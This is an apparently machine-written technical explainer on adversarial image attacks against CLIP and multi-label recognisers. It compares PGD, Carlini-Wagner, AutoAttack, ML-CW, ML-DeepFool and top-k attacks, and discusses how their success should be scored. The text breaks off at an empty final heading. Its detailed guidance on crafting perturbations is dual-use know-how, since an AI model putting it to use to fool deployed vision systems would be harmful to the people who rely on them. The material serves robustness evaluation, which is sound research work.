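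Real images have many thousands of pixel values that change together, so the attack doesn't usually get stuck in such a simple loop. If the loss rises in a nearly straight line across the budget, the best change also lies at the edges, and a coarse step does no harm. A coarse step is riskier when the loss curves inside the budget. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that iterative attacks without restarts explore too little of the space around an image and are highly sensitive to the step size. They replaced PGD's fixed step with a random one and got better results than standard PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without extra computation.

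### A hundred steps of the original attack

In their comparison of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran a total of 200,000 steps for each image and target. A single run of 100 steps is one two-thousandth of that.

Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each value of c "for completeness", although they found that 1,000 steps came within 95% of the optimum in 92% of cases. A budget of 100 steps is only a tenth of the 1,000 that were nearly always enough, and it leaves few for the search for c. Dividing 100 steps among the nine search rounds in Carlini's code would leave eleven for each. Skipping the search, as Torchattacks does by default, saves steps but can make the attack fail.

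Stopping early makes the network look harder to fool than it is. The attack will find no successful change for some images, and for others it will report one that it had not finished shrinking. If the smallest change that works has a length of 0.5 and the attack reports 0.8, the network seems 60% harder to fool. A later attack such as DDN, which was designed to work in few steps, may do better, but the Carlini-Wagner search wasn't designed for that. It did badly even in AttackBench, which allowed 2,000 passes through the network, ten times the computation that 100 steps need.

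### A hundred steps within a budget

The fixed-budget attack solves a much easier problem than CW. It only has to find one successful image inside a small region, without searching for c or shrinking the change. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise quickly and then level off in their PGD runs.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 grey levels and a step size of 2, their robust network kept 50.0% accuracy after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20. Other settings did not lower the accuracy significantly. With the margin loss and 30 steps, the network kept 46.8%.

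Extra steps helped the attack more on MNIST, where Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to move by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered the network's accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%. Twenty runs from different starting points lowered it to 90.4% with 40 steps each and to 89.3% with 100. Part of the reason is that each step moved a pixel value by only 0.01. Crossing the allowed range takes 60 steps, so a 40-step run that starts near the wrong edge may not reach the other one.

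With a budget and step size of 1/255, the same crossing takes two steps. By that measure, which doesn't account for starting points, 100 steps on CLIP are plenty, and another 900 of the same size would probably add little.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST Challenge*, released a second robust MNIST network and invited others to attack it with the same budget. Their leaderboard includes the exact attack that CLIP papers call CW-100, a 100-step PGD run with the margin loss, and later attacks that did better:

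| Attack on the challenge network | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step, margin loss | 96.40% |
| 100 steps, margin loss | 93.04% |
| 100 steps, cross-entropy | 92.52% |
| 100 steps, margin loss, 50 restarts | 89.71% |
| 100 steps, cross-entropy, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| Logit difference, best target label (2018) | 88.85% |
| PGD with more varied starting points (2020) | 88.13% |
| Best attack on the leaderboard (2021) | 88.00% |

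The network made mistakes on 12.00% of the images under the best attack but on only 6.96% under a single run of 100 steps. The single run therefore overestimated the network's robustness by at least five percentage points and exposed at most 58% of its possible mistakes. Fifty restarts recovered most of the difference.

The 2018 entry improved on the restarts by choosing the target label carefully. The usual fixed-budget attack always pushes towards whichever wrong label currently scores highest, but another label may be easier to reach. Carlini and Wagner had already noted that untargeted attacks take less computation than trying every target in turn but are often less accurate. Trying every target is practical with nine wrong digits, but on ImageNet it takes 999 attacks per image.

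The five-point error on MNIST may not carry over to CLIP, because MNIST is unusual in its large budgets and simple black-and-white shapes. The best available check for CLIP is to compare CW-100 with stronger attacks on the same models.

### What the margin loss adds

Lu and colleagues made that comparison on 16 single-label datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and sets of food, flower and satellite images. They tested plain CLIP and six versions, including their own model, UCAT, whose image encoders had been fine-tuned on attacked images. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with a budget of 1/255 for all three attacks.

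| Model | No attack | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.45 | 3.46 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| TeCoA | 43.83 | 29.86 | 29.25 | 28.74 |
| FARE | 53.00 | 12.81 | 12.64 | 2.33 |
| PMG-AFT | 53.72 | 31.63 | 22.25 | 17.88 |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.91 | 31.55 | 31.28 | 30.52 |
| Comp-TGA | 52.09 | 31.40 | 31.16 | 26.24 |
| UCAT | 54.17 | 32.20 | 31.41 | 30.58 |

Under PGD, PMG-AFT ranks second, barely half a point behind UCAT. The gap grows to more than nine points under CW and nearly thirteen under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would rank PMG-AFT above TeCoA, although TeCoA scores almost eleven points higher under AutoAttack. For the other six models, switching from PGD to CW changed the average by less than one point, and on plain CLIP the CW attack was slightly weaker than PGD.

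The gradients of the two losses explain why they usually agree. The gradient of cross-entropy is

Σ pᵢ (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over all wrong labels i

so it pushes towards every wrong label in proportion to that label's probability. The margin loss pushes only towards the highest one, m, and its gradient is ∇z_m − ∇z_y. In the street photograph, if "car" is the correct label, cross-entropy puts 88% of its weight on "person" and 12% on "bicycle", while the margin loss puts everything on "person". PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value, so the overall size of the gradient doesn't matter unless the computer rounds it to zero. CLIP's softmax is very sharp, so one wrong label will often dominate, and the two losses will then give nearly the same directions.

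PCAM, a set of tissue images that either contain a tumour or don't, has only two labels, so there is just one wrong label and the directions are identical. As expected, PGD and CW scores are within half a point of each other for six of the seven models. The exception is again PMG-AFT, which keeps 55.52% accuracy under PGD and 14.26% under CW. Its accuracy without an attack is 56.13%, so PGD had almost no effect.

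The choice of loss alone can't produce that gap if the arithmetic is exact and the other settings match. Either the gradient of cross-entropy became too small for the computer to represent, which also defeated earlier attacks on defensive distillation, or the two attacks differed in some other way. In both cases, PGD's score on PCAM reflects a failed attack, not a robust model. PMG-AFT's accuracy is lower under CW than under PGD on all 16 datasets, and even without PCAM its average falls from 30.0% to 22.8%.

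### What CW-100 misses

FARE's average accuracy is about 12.6% under both PGD and CW, but it falls to 2.33% under AutoAttack. Similar results under PGD and CW therefore don't show that 12.6% is close to its true robustness. On STL10, a set of everyday objects and animals in ten classes, FARE keeps 43.35% accuracy under CW and 10.18% under AutoAttack. On PCAM, it keeps 48.86% under CW and 5.15% under AutoAttack.

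On PCAM, cross-entropy and the margin loss give the same gradient direction, so AutoAttack's advantage must come from something other than the choice of loss. The most likely explanation is that its gradient attacks adjust their step size during the run. If so, CW-100 had enough steps to succeed, but they were the wrong size.

CW-100 can miss the same weakness in other models at a larger budget. Lu and colleagues also trained each model against a stronger attack and tested it at 2/255. TeCoA and TGA-ZSR then scored almost the same under CW, at 19.96% and 19.86%. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA scored 19.48% and TGA-ZSR only 12.30%. In this test, CW-100 gave scores that were too high and failed to show a seven-point difference between the two models.

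Even the AutoAttack figures are upper bounds, and Lu and colleagues used only two of its four attacks. The standard version is more thorough but slow. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* describes the computation required as AutoAttack's main limitation, although RobustBench, a leading public comparison of robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. A single run of CW-100 takes less computation, which makes it useful for catching a model like PMG-AFT early, but it is much less useful for showing that a model is robust.

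The scores for plain CLIP need extra caution because two tables from Lu and colleagues give different averages at 1/255. The average under PGD is 3.46% in one table and 0.05% in the other, and the average under AutoAttack is 0.51% and 5.58%. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Yu and colleagues list an average robust accuracy of 42.09% for TGA-ZSR on 16 datasets, while Lu and colleagues measured 31.55% under PGD. Their accuracies without an attack also differ (56.44% and 49.91%), so the two groups probably tested different trained copies of the model.

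### Checking whether an attack worked

A few simple checks can expose a weak attack without a stronger one to compare it with. The most basic is that a larger budget should never raise the model's score. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 2/255, so an attacker with the larger budget could at worst reuse the earlier images. One of Lu and colleagues' results fails this check. In a 100-step PGD test on MS-COCO, TeCoA's mAP rose from 38.90% at 1/255 to 42.10% at 2/255. Its true value at 2/255 can't be above 38.90%, so the attack at 2/255 must have missed harmful changes that the attack at 1/255 found.

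More steps shouldn't raise the score, but they can if the attack returns only its last image, as the code by Xing and colleagues does. An image may fool the model at step 60 but drift back to the correct label by step 100. The tester can prevent this by saving the first successful image, which takes almost no extra computation because the attack already computes the logits at every step. If the score still falls noticeably between 100 and 200 steps, the attack hadn't finished at 100 steps. If it doesn't fall, the attack may have converged or may be jumping back and forth, so it makes sense to repeat the test with a smaller step size and several starting points.

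An attack with a very large budget should destroy the model's accuracy. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. They used this to question an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. A classifier gives the same answer to every such image, so on ten equally common classes it would be right 10% of the time, and a competent attack should bring accuracy at least that low. If a model keeps a high score at such budgets, the attack is too weak, whatever the model scores at 1/255.

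The accuracy of a model with no defence should also fall to near zero at a fairly small budget. Lu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 0.27% for plain CLIP under CW at 2/255. The attack is less dependable at 1/255, where plain CLIP's accuracy on STL10 was 26.01% under CW and 3.18% under AutoAttack. If CW-100 misses that many mistakes in an undefended model, a similar score for a defended one is weak evidence that the defence works.

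The lowest score is the one that counts, and which attack gives it can vary by dataset. On DTD, a collection of textures, TeCoA scored 17.23% under CW and 17.29% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack was stronger on average. The two attacks may also succeed on different images, so taking the worst result for each image can give a score below both.

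## How must the attack change when an image has several labels?

The Carlini-Wagner margin loss compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the other labels, which makes little sense when several labels are correct. Against a multi-label recogniser, the attacker has to decide which labels to change and which to leave unchanged. The loss also has to suit the rule that turns the recogniser's scores into a list of labels, whether that rule is a threshold or top-k.

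### Where the single-label margin goes wrong

When an image has several labels, the usual untargeted attack can count as a success without changing the recogniser's answer. Suppose an image shows a person and a dog, and the recogniser gives logits of 3.0 for "person", 2.5 for "dog", −1 for "car" and −2 for "boat". If the attacker treats "person" as the correct label, the attack lowers its logit and raises the highest other one, "dog", so it only has to close a gap of 0.5. It counts as a success at 2.7 for "person" and 2.8 for "dog", even though both logits are still well above 0 and are still the top two.

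With κ set to 50, as in the code used for many CLIP tests, the attack continues past this point. If the two logits change at the same rate, "person" drops to 0 just as "dog" reaches 5.5, so the attack removes one correct label but makes the other harder to remove.

The change needed for a real mistake depends on the attacker's aim and on the recogniser's rule:

| Aim | What has to happen | Total change in logits |
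|---|---|---|
| Success in the single-label attack on "person" | "dog" passes "person" | 0.5 |
| Any mistake, threshold at 0 | "car" rises above 0 | 1.0 |
| Remove "person", threshold at 0 | "person" falls below 0 | 3.0 |
| Any mistake, top-2 | "car" passes "dog" | 3.5 |
| Remove "person", top-2 | "car" passes "person" | 4.0 |
| Remove both, threshold at 0 | "person" and "dog" fall below 0 | 5.5 |
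| Remove both, top-2 | "car" and "boat" pass both | 8.5 |

The top-2 rule depends on the gap of 3.5 between the lowest correct logit and the highest wrong one, while the threshold rule depends on each logit's distance from 0. Lowering all four logits by 4 would therefore empty the threshold list but leave the top-2 list unchanged. A loss built around a threshold of 0 would be useless on CLIP, where all the logits can be far above 0.

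These totals are distances in logits, not pixels. One change to the image moves many logits at once, and some labels respond more than others, so the smallest total doesn't always mean the smallest change to the image. Tondi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *JMA*, make a related criticism of the Carlini-Wagner loss. The loss works on two logits at a time and ignores the rest, which they consider far from optimal when an attacker has to change several labels together.

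### The multi-label Carlini-Wagner attack

Song and colleagues replaced the single margin with a separate penalty for each label. In their attack, ML-CW, the attacker sorts the labels into a set A to change, a set B to keep, and a set C to ignore. Each label is either present or absent, so the attacker doesn't need to specify new values for the labels in A. To remove the person from the example and keep the dog, the attacker could put "person" in A, "dog" in B, and "car" and "boat" in C.

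For a network with sigmoid outputs p and a threshold of 0.5, the attack solves this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ + λ · Σᵢ max( sᵢ (pᵢ − 0.5), 0 )

The sum covers the labels in A and B. The sign sᵢ is +1 if the attacker wants label i to be absent and −1 if the attacker wants it to be present. At the start, "person" has a score of 0.95 and adds 0.45 to the sum, while "dog", at 0.92, adds nothing. If the search lowered the score for "dog" to 0.40, its term would become 0.10 and start to push the score back up. "Car" and "boat" are not in the sum, so the recogniser may end up reporting either one.

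The constant λ serves the same purpose as c in the original attack. Song and colleagues start it at 100,000 and run ten rounds of up to 1,000 steps each, multiplying λ by ten after a failure and halving it after a success. Unlike the search for c in Carlini's code, this procedure doesn't converge on the smallest value that works. Even if every round succeeds, λ is about 195 in the tenth, so the attack never uses a smaller value, even if one would have produced a smaller change to the image.

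With many labels, the attack may not meet all the conditions, so Song and colleagues keep the change that meets the most, and the smaller one if two are tied. This rule treats all conditions as equally important, which can produce odd results. In one of their tests, the attacker had to change two labels and keep eighteen, so the unaltered image already met eighteen of the twenty conditions. A change that flipped both target labels but disturbed three others would meet only seventeen, so the rule would rank it below the unaltered image.

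Like the original attack, ML-CW has no budget limiting how much it can change an image. In *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*, van Thiel used it to flip as many of the 80 MS-COCO labels as possible. It flipped about 77 on average, but the largest change to a pixel value averaged 0.32 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 82 grey levels, which is easy to see.

### Scores or logits?

Song and colleagues apply the penalty to the sigmoid scores, which makes it almost the same as f₄, the shortfall from a probability of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner had found f₄ weak because of its flat gradient.

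The sigmoid has the same flat regions. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at the threshold, 0.045 at a logit of 3, 0.0003 at 8 and less than a millionth at 14. The slope for "person" in the example is about a fifth of the maximum, which doesn't hinder the attack much, but the tiny slope at a logit of 14 could be a serious obstacle.

A large λ can make up for this, within limits. In the formula above, the gradient of the distance term always has a length of 1 and pulls the search back toward the original image. If the gradient of the logit also has a length of 1, the search can start only if λ times the slope of the sigmoid is more than 1. With a λ of 100,000, it can start from logits up to about 11.5, and each tenfold increase in λ raises that limit by another 2.3. This may be why Song and colleagues start with such a large λ. But, as with f₄, such a large constant hinders the search near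 the boundary.

When an attack targets several labels, their slopes also differ. A label at a logit of 1 has a slope almost 600 times that of a label at 8, so the search makes little progress on the second label until it has changed the first.

Song and colleagues tested whether ML-CW could remove one label, add another and keep eighteen. It changed 95% of the target labels on the 2007 edition of PASCAL VOC and 98% on the 2012 edition, so the flat regions were not a serious barrier on the network they tested. They had trained it with a label-ranking loss instead of cross-entropy, which may have left its scores less extreme. They didn't run the same attack on logits, so it isn't clear how much smaller the changes to the images could have been.

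Later papers use the name ML-CW for different formulas. Tondi and colleagues describe it with logits:

Σᵢ max( γ + sᵢ zᵢ, 0 )

Here γ is a safety margin, like κ in the original attack. The slope before a label flips is always 1, so this version adds no flat regions. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) applies the hinge to outputs between −1 and 1, with a threshold of 0. If those outputs are rescaled sigmoid scores, the slope doubles, but the curve is just as flat at the ends. Van Thiel's formula uses sigmoid scores and the L∞ norm, and it is printed with the sign reversed, so minimising it would push labels away from the attacker's goal. As with CW-100, a result for "ML-CW" means little unless the paper also gives the loss.

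### Hinge or cross-entropy?

Many multi-label attacks use PGD with binary cross-entropy (BCE), the usual training loss, summed over the labels. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (2022) describes an attack that raises this loss for the correct answers, within a fixed budget. Van Thiel's baseline attack, a variant of repeated gradient-sign steps with momentum, instead lowers the loss for the wrong answers the attacker wants.

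Both push a label in the same direction, but with very different strengths. The table shows how strongly each one pushes the logit of a present label that the attacker wants to remove. The label flips when its logit falls below 0.

| Loss | Logit 8 | Logit 3 | Logit 1 | Logit −1 | Logit −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge on the logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge on the sigmoid score | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
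| BCE, towards "absent" | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| BCE, away from "present" | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

Suppose an attacker wants to remove both "person" and "dog", and has so far brought the logit for "person" to 1 and the logit for "dog" to −1. "Dog" has already flipped, so the hinge loss puts all its weight on "person". Minimizing BCE with both labels set to "absent" still puts 27% of the weight on "dog", and maximizing BCE with both set to "present" puts 73% there, leaving only 27% for the label that still needs to flip. PGD's sign function doesn't correct this, because it is applied after the labels' gradients are added together.

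The "away" version can still start with sensible weights. On the original four logits, with all four labels as targets, it puts about half the weight on "car", the label closest to the threshold. But after "car" has flipped, its weight keeps growing and the weights on the other three labels shrink.

One weakness of the hinge is that it leaves labels right at the threshold. When Song and colleagues used ML-CW to remove "person" or add "sheep", the average scores for these labels were close to 0.5. They also found that saving the altered images as JPEGs undid much of the effect of both ML-CW and another attack that pushed scores further. A positive γ in the logit version lets the attacker choose the size of the margin, while BCE produces a margin without an extra setting.

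The two losses also affect the labels in B differently. A hinge term for "dog" has no effect while the label's logit is above 0, whereas a BCE term keeps pushing the logit up even at 2.5, well above the threshold. The 2022 paper includes a version with such a BCE term for every label outside the target set. Mahmood and Elhamifar (2024) report in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* that the gradient for changing some labels often points nearly opposite to the gradient for holding the rest, which weakens the attack.

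If the attacker only wants as many mistakes as possible, a loss with flat ends can be the better choice. Van Thiel attacked all 80 labels of an MS-COCO image with BCE and a budget of 0.02, and 14 of them ended with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The attack had used part of its budget to move these labels without flipping them. BCE towards the wrong answer pushes hardest on the labels farthest from flipping, while a small budget should go to the labels closest to flipping.

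Van Thiel therefore tried a loss that is linear in the sigmoid score, which pushes hardest on labels near the threshold and less on those further away on either side. A blend of this loss with BCE, called SLAM, did better at small budgets. On a NUS-WIDE model with a budget of about three grey levels, it raised the average number of flipped labels from 7.1 to 11.5 out of 81. On an MS-COCO model that was easier to attack, SLAM no longer had an advantage at that budget, and both losses flipped about 70 of the 80 labels. The advantage doesn't carry over to ML-CW's original task, because an attacker who has to remove a particular label must do so even if it is far from the threshold.

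### Attacks that treat the network as linear

ML-CW and PGD take many small steps. Other attacks use the gradients to calculate the whole change, treating each output as changing in proportion to the change in the pixels. Song and colleagues adapted DeepFool, a single-label attack of this kind, into ML-DeepFool. For each label in A and B, they write an inequality that the change has to satisfy, such as "the score of 'dog' stays at or above 0.5". They then calculate a step with a pseudo-inverse, a formula for the shortest solution to a set of linear equations, and repeat this up to twenty times.

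The pseudo-inverse solves equations, but the constraints on the labels are inequalities. A label that should stay present may have any score of 0.5 or higher, but the formula sets its target at exactly 0.5, so it moves the labels in B to the threshold along with those in A.

Suppose the attack works on logits, and the gradients of the four logits are perpendicular and have length 1. Removing "person" and leaving the other labels alone takes a change of length 3. The pseudo-inverse moves all four logits to 0, which requires a length of √(3² + 2.5² + 1² + 2²) = 4.5. This change is 50% longer, and it leaves the other three labels on the verge of flipping, though their logits didn't need to move. With 80 labels, the excess could be much larger.

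ML-DeepFool also works on scores instead of logits, which makes its linear estimate poor. The score for "person" has to fall by 0.45, and its slope with respect to the logit is 0.045, so the estimate is that the logit must fall by 10, when the true figure is 3. For a logit of 8, the estimate would be about 1,500, when the true figure is 8.

Both problems probably make ML-DeepFool's changes larger. In the test with two labels to change and eighteen to keep, the changes averaged 11.1 grey levels per pixel value (root mean square) on the 2007 PASCAL VOC images, compared with 2.4 for ML-CW. Song and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of satisfying many linear conditions together. Their printed algorithm also adds the running total of all earlier steps to the image each time, instead of the latest step. If their code does the same, this would make the changes even larger.

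Tondi and colleagues avoid both problems in their own attack, JMA, by working on logits and keeping the inequalities. Let J be the table of gradients, with one row per logit. The shortest change to the image that shifts the logits by d has a squared length of

dᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ d

JMA looks for the shift d that minimizes this quantity while putting every label on the side the attacker wants. In the simplified example, that shift is −3 for "person" and 0 for the rest. Real networks aren't linear, so the calculated change may not work. If it doesn't, JMA takes a small step in that direction and recalculates. Once a change works, JMA shrinks it with a binary search between the original and altered images.

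Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Multi-label Adversarial Examples by Linear Programming*, also keep the inequalities, but they minimise the largest change to any pixel value. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, their attack, MLA-LP, solves this problem:

minimise ε such that −ε ≤ δⱼ ≤ ε for every pixel value j, and the estimated loss of every label is no higher than its loss at the threshold

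The loss here measures how far a label is from the attacker's goal. Every condition is linear in δ and ε, so a standard linear programming solver can find the exact optimum. However, a 448 by 448 colour image has 602,112 values, which gives over 1.2 million conditions in addition to those for the labels. If the attacker wants to change only one label and ignores the rest, the solution is a gradient-sign step just large enough to reach the threshold. The solver becomes useful when several labels require different changes to the same pixels.

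A linear estimate can be much more accurate when it approximates the loss instead of the score. With cross-entropy, the estimated drop needed in the "person" logit is 2.5, close to the true 3. But van Thiel describes the loss in MLA-LP as the plain difference between score and target, which would make the estimate 10 again.

An exact solution to the linear problem is only as accurate as the linear approximation of the network. When van Thiel targeted all 80 MS-COCO labels, MLA-LP flipped 12 on average. The gradient-sign attack with BCE flipped 47 within the same budget, because it recalculates the gradient at every step.

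### Attacks on the order of the labels

A top-k recogniser has no fixed threshold, so an attack on it has to change the order of the labels. Song and colleagues proposed two such attacks, Rank I and Rank II. In Rank I, every label that should be present has to score higher than the labels in C, which in turn have to score higher than every label that should be absent. The loss includes only the worst violation of each kind, such as the gap between the highest-scoring label that should be absent and the lowest-scoring label that should be present.

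Rank I can fail in the same way as the single-label margin. Suppose the attacker wants to remove "dog" and keep the other three labels as they are. "Person" should then rank above "dog", "car" and "boat". It already does, so the loss is 0 and the attack does not change the image. Song and colleagues noticed this problem. When they tried to remove "person" from 100 images with Rank I, the attack changed the pixel values by only 0.14 grey levels on average and left "person" above the threshold in 98 of them.

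Rank II adds two conditions. A label the attacker removes has to fall below every label in B that was already absent, and a label the attacker adds has to rise above every label in B that was already present. "Dog" now has to fall below "boat", which is 4.5 lower, although a drop of 2.5 would satisfy the threshold. In the same test, Rank II removed "person" from all 100 images, but its changes were over three times as large as ML-CW's (5.2 grey levels compared with 1.6). It failed to add "sheep" in 15% of images, because a label can rank first and still score below 0.5.

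*TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) presents attacks designed for top-k lists. The untargeted attack tries to push every correct label out of the top k. Its loss is the highest score of any correct label minus the (k + 1)th-highest score overall, or 0 if that difference is negative. The paper uses scores between 0 and 1, but the method is easier to follow on logits. In the four-label example with k = 2, the highest correct logit is 3.0 and the third-highest logit is −1, so the loss is 4.

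The label in position k + 1 can change from step to step, and it may be a correct one. If "car" rose to 3.1, for instance, "dog" would be third, and the attack would start pushing "dog" up. Hu and colleagues therefore replace this single gap with the average gap between the highest correct label and each label outside the top k. Here the gaps are 4 for "car" and 5 for "boat", so the loss becomes 4.5, and the attack raises both labels at once. The average is never smaller than the original loss, and gradient descent can minimise it without sorting the labels.

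In the targeted attack by Hu and colleagues, the attacker chooses the k wrong labels that should fill the list. The loss is the sum of the k highest scores minus the sum of the chosen labels' scores, and it reaches 0 only when the two sums are equal. If the attacker wants to replace "person" and "dog" with "car" and "boat", the loss starts at 5.5 − (−3) = 8.5, as shown in the last row of the first table. Hu and colleagues show that this loss can also be written as a sum of hinges, one per label, around a threshold that the attack adjusts. This makes it close to ML-CW on logits, which uses a fixed threshold.

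Giving every label its own hinge helps when the list is long. Hu and colleagues compared their targeted attack with a version of Rank I that looks only at the highest unwanted label and the lowest wanted one. On PASCAL VOC with the hardest targets, their attack filled a list of three labels in 76% of cases and the Rank I version did so in 68%, with changes to the image of about the same size. For a list of ten, the figures were 57% and 39%.

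Researchers still use these attacks as reference points. *MLA-CoE* (2026), which introduces an attack for cases where the attacker sees only the final labels, lists MLA-LP, TkML-AP and the multi-label versions of Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool among the main existing methods.

An attack built for one list length may fail on a longer one. If no correct label is in the top three, none is in the top two, but one may well be in fourth place. When Hu and colleagues ran their untargeted attack with k = 3 on PASCAL VOC, it succeeded on 99.6% of images if the recogniser returned three labels, but on only 3.6% if it returned five.

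Hu and colleagues' success formula doesn't quite match their loss. The loss falls to 0 only when every correct label has left the top k. But under the formula, an attack succeeds and stops as soon as one correct label is missing from the top k, provided the list is long enough to hold them all. In the example, a top-2 list of "person" and "car" would count as a success, although the recogniser still finds the person.

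## What should count as a successful attack on an image with many labels?

An untargeted attack on a single-label classifier either changes the answer or fails. When an image has several labels, the same altered image can fully achieve one attacker's goal and be useless for another's. The choice of score matters just as much, because some common scores can stay perfect even when the recogniser no longer reports any labels for any image.

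### The attacker's goals

The easiest goal is to change any label at all. Song and colleagues tested more specific goals: hiding one label ("person"), adding one ("sheep"), swapping a present label for an absent one while keeping the rest, and reversing every label. Other researchers have tried to hide all the labels, or to push the correct ones out of a top-k list. Liu and colleagues instead tried to make the recogniser return at least a set number of labels, which they call "showing many labels".

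The image from the previous section shows a person and a dog, and the model assigns it logits of 3 for "person", 2.5 for "dog", −1 for "car" and −2 for "boat". Suppose one attack, called the swap here, changes these to −1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −2. Another, called the fade, lowers all four by 4, to −1, −1.5, −5 and −6.

| Goal | Swap | Fade |
|---|---|---|
| Change any label, threshold at 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
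| Hide "person", threshold at 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| Hide "person" and keep the other three labels | fails ("car" appears) | fails ("dog" disappears) |
| Replace "person" with "car" and keep the rest | succeeds | fails |
| Hide every label, threshold at 0 | fails | succeeds |
| Show at least three labels | fails | fails |
| Push "person" out of the top 2 | succeeds | fails |
| Push both correct labels out of the top 2 | fails | fails |

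If an attack must reach a set number of labels to succeed, its success rate depends heavily on that number. Liu and colleagues used ML-CW to add labels to MS-COCO images. Against one recogniser, it succeeded on every image when the target was 65 labels and on none when the target was all 80. An attack that made the recogniser report 79 labels would also have failed to meet the target of 80.

All-or-nothing success rates hide partial successes in the same way. Suppose an image has three correct labels, and one attack leaves two of them in the top three while another leaves only one. The success formula of Hu and colleagues treats both as full successes. Su, Wu and Zhu, in *Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting*, propose a softer measure of failure:

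number of correct labels still in the top k / min(number of correct labels, k)

This gives 2/3 for the first attack and 1/3 for the second. The soft success rate is 1 minus the average of this fraction. Su and colleagues also report how many correct labels end up with a score below 0.5. For four of the weaker attacks on MS-COCO, with k = 3, the results in per cent were:

| Attack | Strict success | Soft success | Correct labels below 0.5 |
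|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 18.10 | 51.62 | 40.55 |
| 40 gradient-sign steps with momentum | 22.20 | 56.87 | 37.35 |
| ML-DeepFool | 23.60 | 31.19 | 44.37 |
| ML-CW | 25.00 | 33.94 | 45.59 |

Of the four attacks, the momentum attack is the best by soft success and the worst by the number of labels below 0.5. ML-CW is the best on the other two measures. The strict column doesn't match its printed definition, which is Hu and colleagues' formula. Under that formula, any attack with some soft success counts as a full strict success, so the soft rate could never exceed the strict rate. The strict rates in the column probably count only attacks that removed every correct label from the list.

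### Six scores for the same attack

Most papers on multi-label recognition score the recogniser over a whole set of images. Suppose n images have T correct labels in total, drawn from m possible labels, and H of those T correct labels appear in the top-k lists.

| Score | Definition |
|---|---|
| Exact match | share of images for which every label is right |
| Hamming loss | wrong yes-or-no decisions / (n · m) |
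| mAP | average precision (AP) of each label, averaged over labels |
| P@k | H / (n · k) |
| R@k | H / T |
| F1@k | 2H / (n · k + T) |

A label's AP is based on a ranking of all the images by their score for that label, from highest to lowest. For each image that really has the label, the calculation takes the share of images up to and including that one that have it. AP is the average of these shares. *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists AP and mAP as the most common measures.

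To see how the scores differ, add two more images to the example:

| Image | person | dog | car | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (person, dog) | 3 | 2.5 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 (person, car) | 2 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 3 (boat) | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0 and k = 2, the scores in per cent are:

| Score | No attack | Swap on image 1 | Fade on image 1 | Fade on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
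| Exact match | 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Hamming loss | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 41.7 |
| mAP | 100 | 95.8 | 83.3 | 100 |
| P@2 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| R@2 | 100 | 80.0 | 100 | 100 |
| F1@2 | 90.9 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 90.9 |

Exact match and Hamming loss compare each logit with a fixed threshold. The top-k scores compare the labels within one image, so the fade has no effect on them. mAP compares different images on the same label. The fade lowers image 1's logit for "dog" to −1.5, below the −1 of image 2, which has no dog, so mAP falls. If all three images fade by the same amount, their order is the same as before the attack and mAP goes back to 100%, although the recogniser now returns no labels.

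Hamming loss has a different weakness when most labels are absent. An MS-COCO image has on average about 2.9 of the 80 labels, so a recogniser that always returns an empty list is wrong on only 3.6% of its decisions. One recogniser that Liu and colleagues attacked had a Hamming loss of 1.5% before any attack. An attack that hid every label would therefore raise the loss by only about two percentage points.

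Song and colleagues reduce this problem by computing Hamming loss separately for the labels the attacker wants to change and the labels it wants to keep. On PASCAL VOC 2007, ML-CW had 95% success on its two target labels, which is a Hamming loss of 5.0%, and a loss of 0.4% on the eighteen labels it had to keep. The loss over all twenty labels would have been under 1%, mostly because the eighteen were easy to keep.

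### One result in three columns

P@k, R@k and F1@k may look like three results, but they all depend on the same count, H. If the recogniser returns exactly k labels for every image and the tester pools the counts over all images, then

R@k / P@k = (n · k) / T

No attack can change the right-hand side, which is k divided by the average number of correct labels per image. In the example it is 6/5, so R@2 is always 1.2 times P@2, and the swap lowers all three scores by exactly 20%. On MS-COCO with k = 3, R@3 is about 1.03 times P@3. With pooled counts, a table of all three scores therefore contains only one result about the attack.

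Precision and recall can move separately if the tester calculates recall for each image before averaging, because losing a label then lowers recall more on an image with few labels. They can also move separately when the number of returned labels varies. *MCANet* (2025), a system for assessing hurricane damage from drone images, pools its counts too, but returns every label with a probability above 0.5. If an attack made such a system return only the label with the highest probability, precision could rise while recall fell.

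### Losing a label without losing the score

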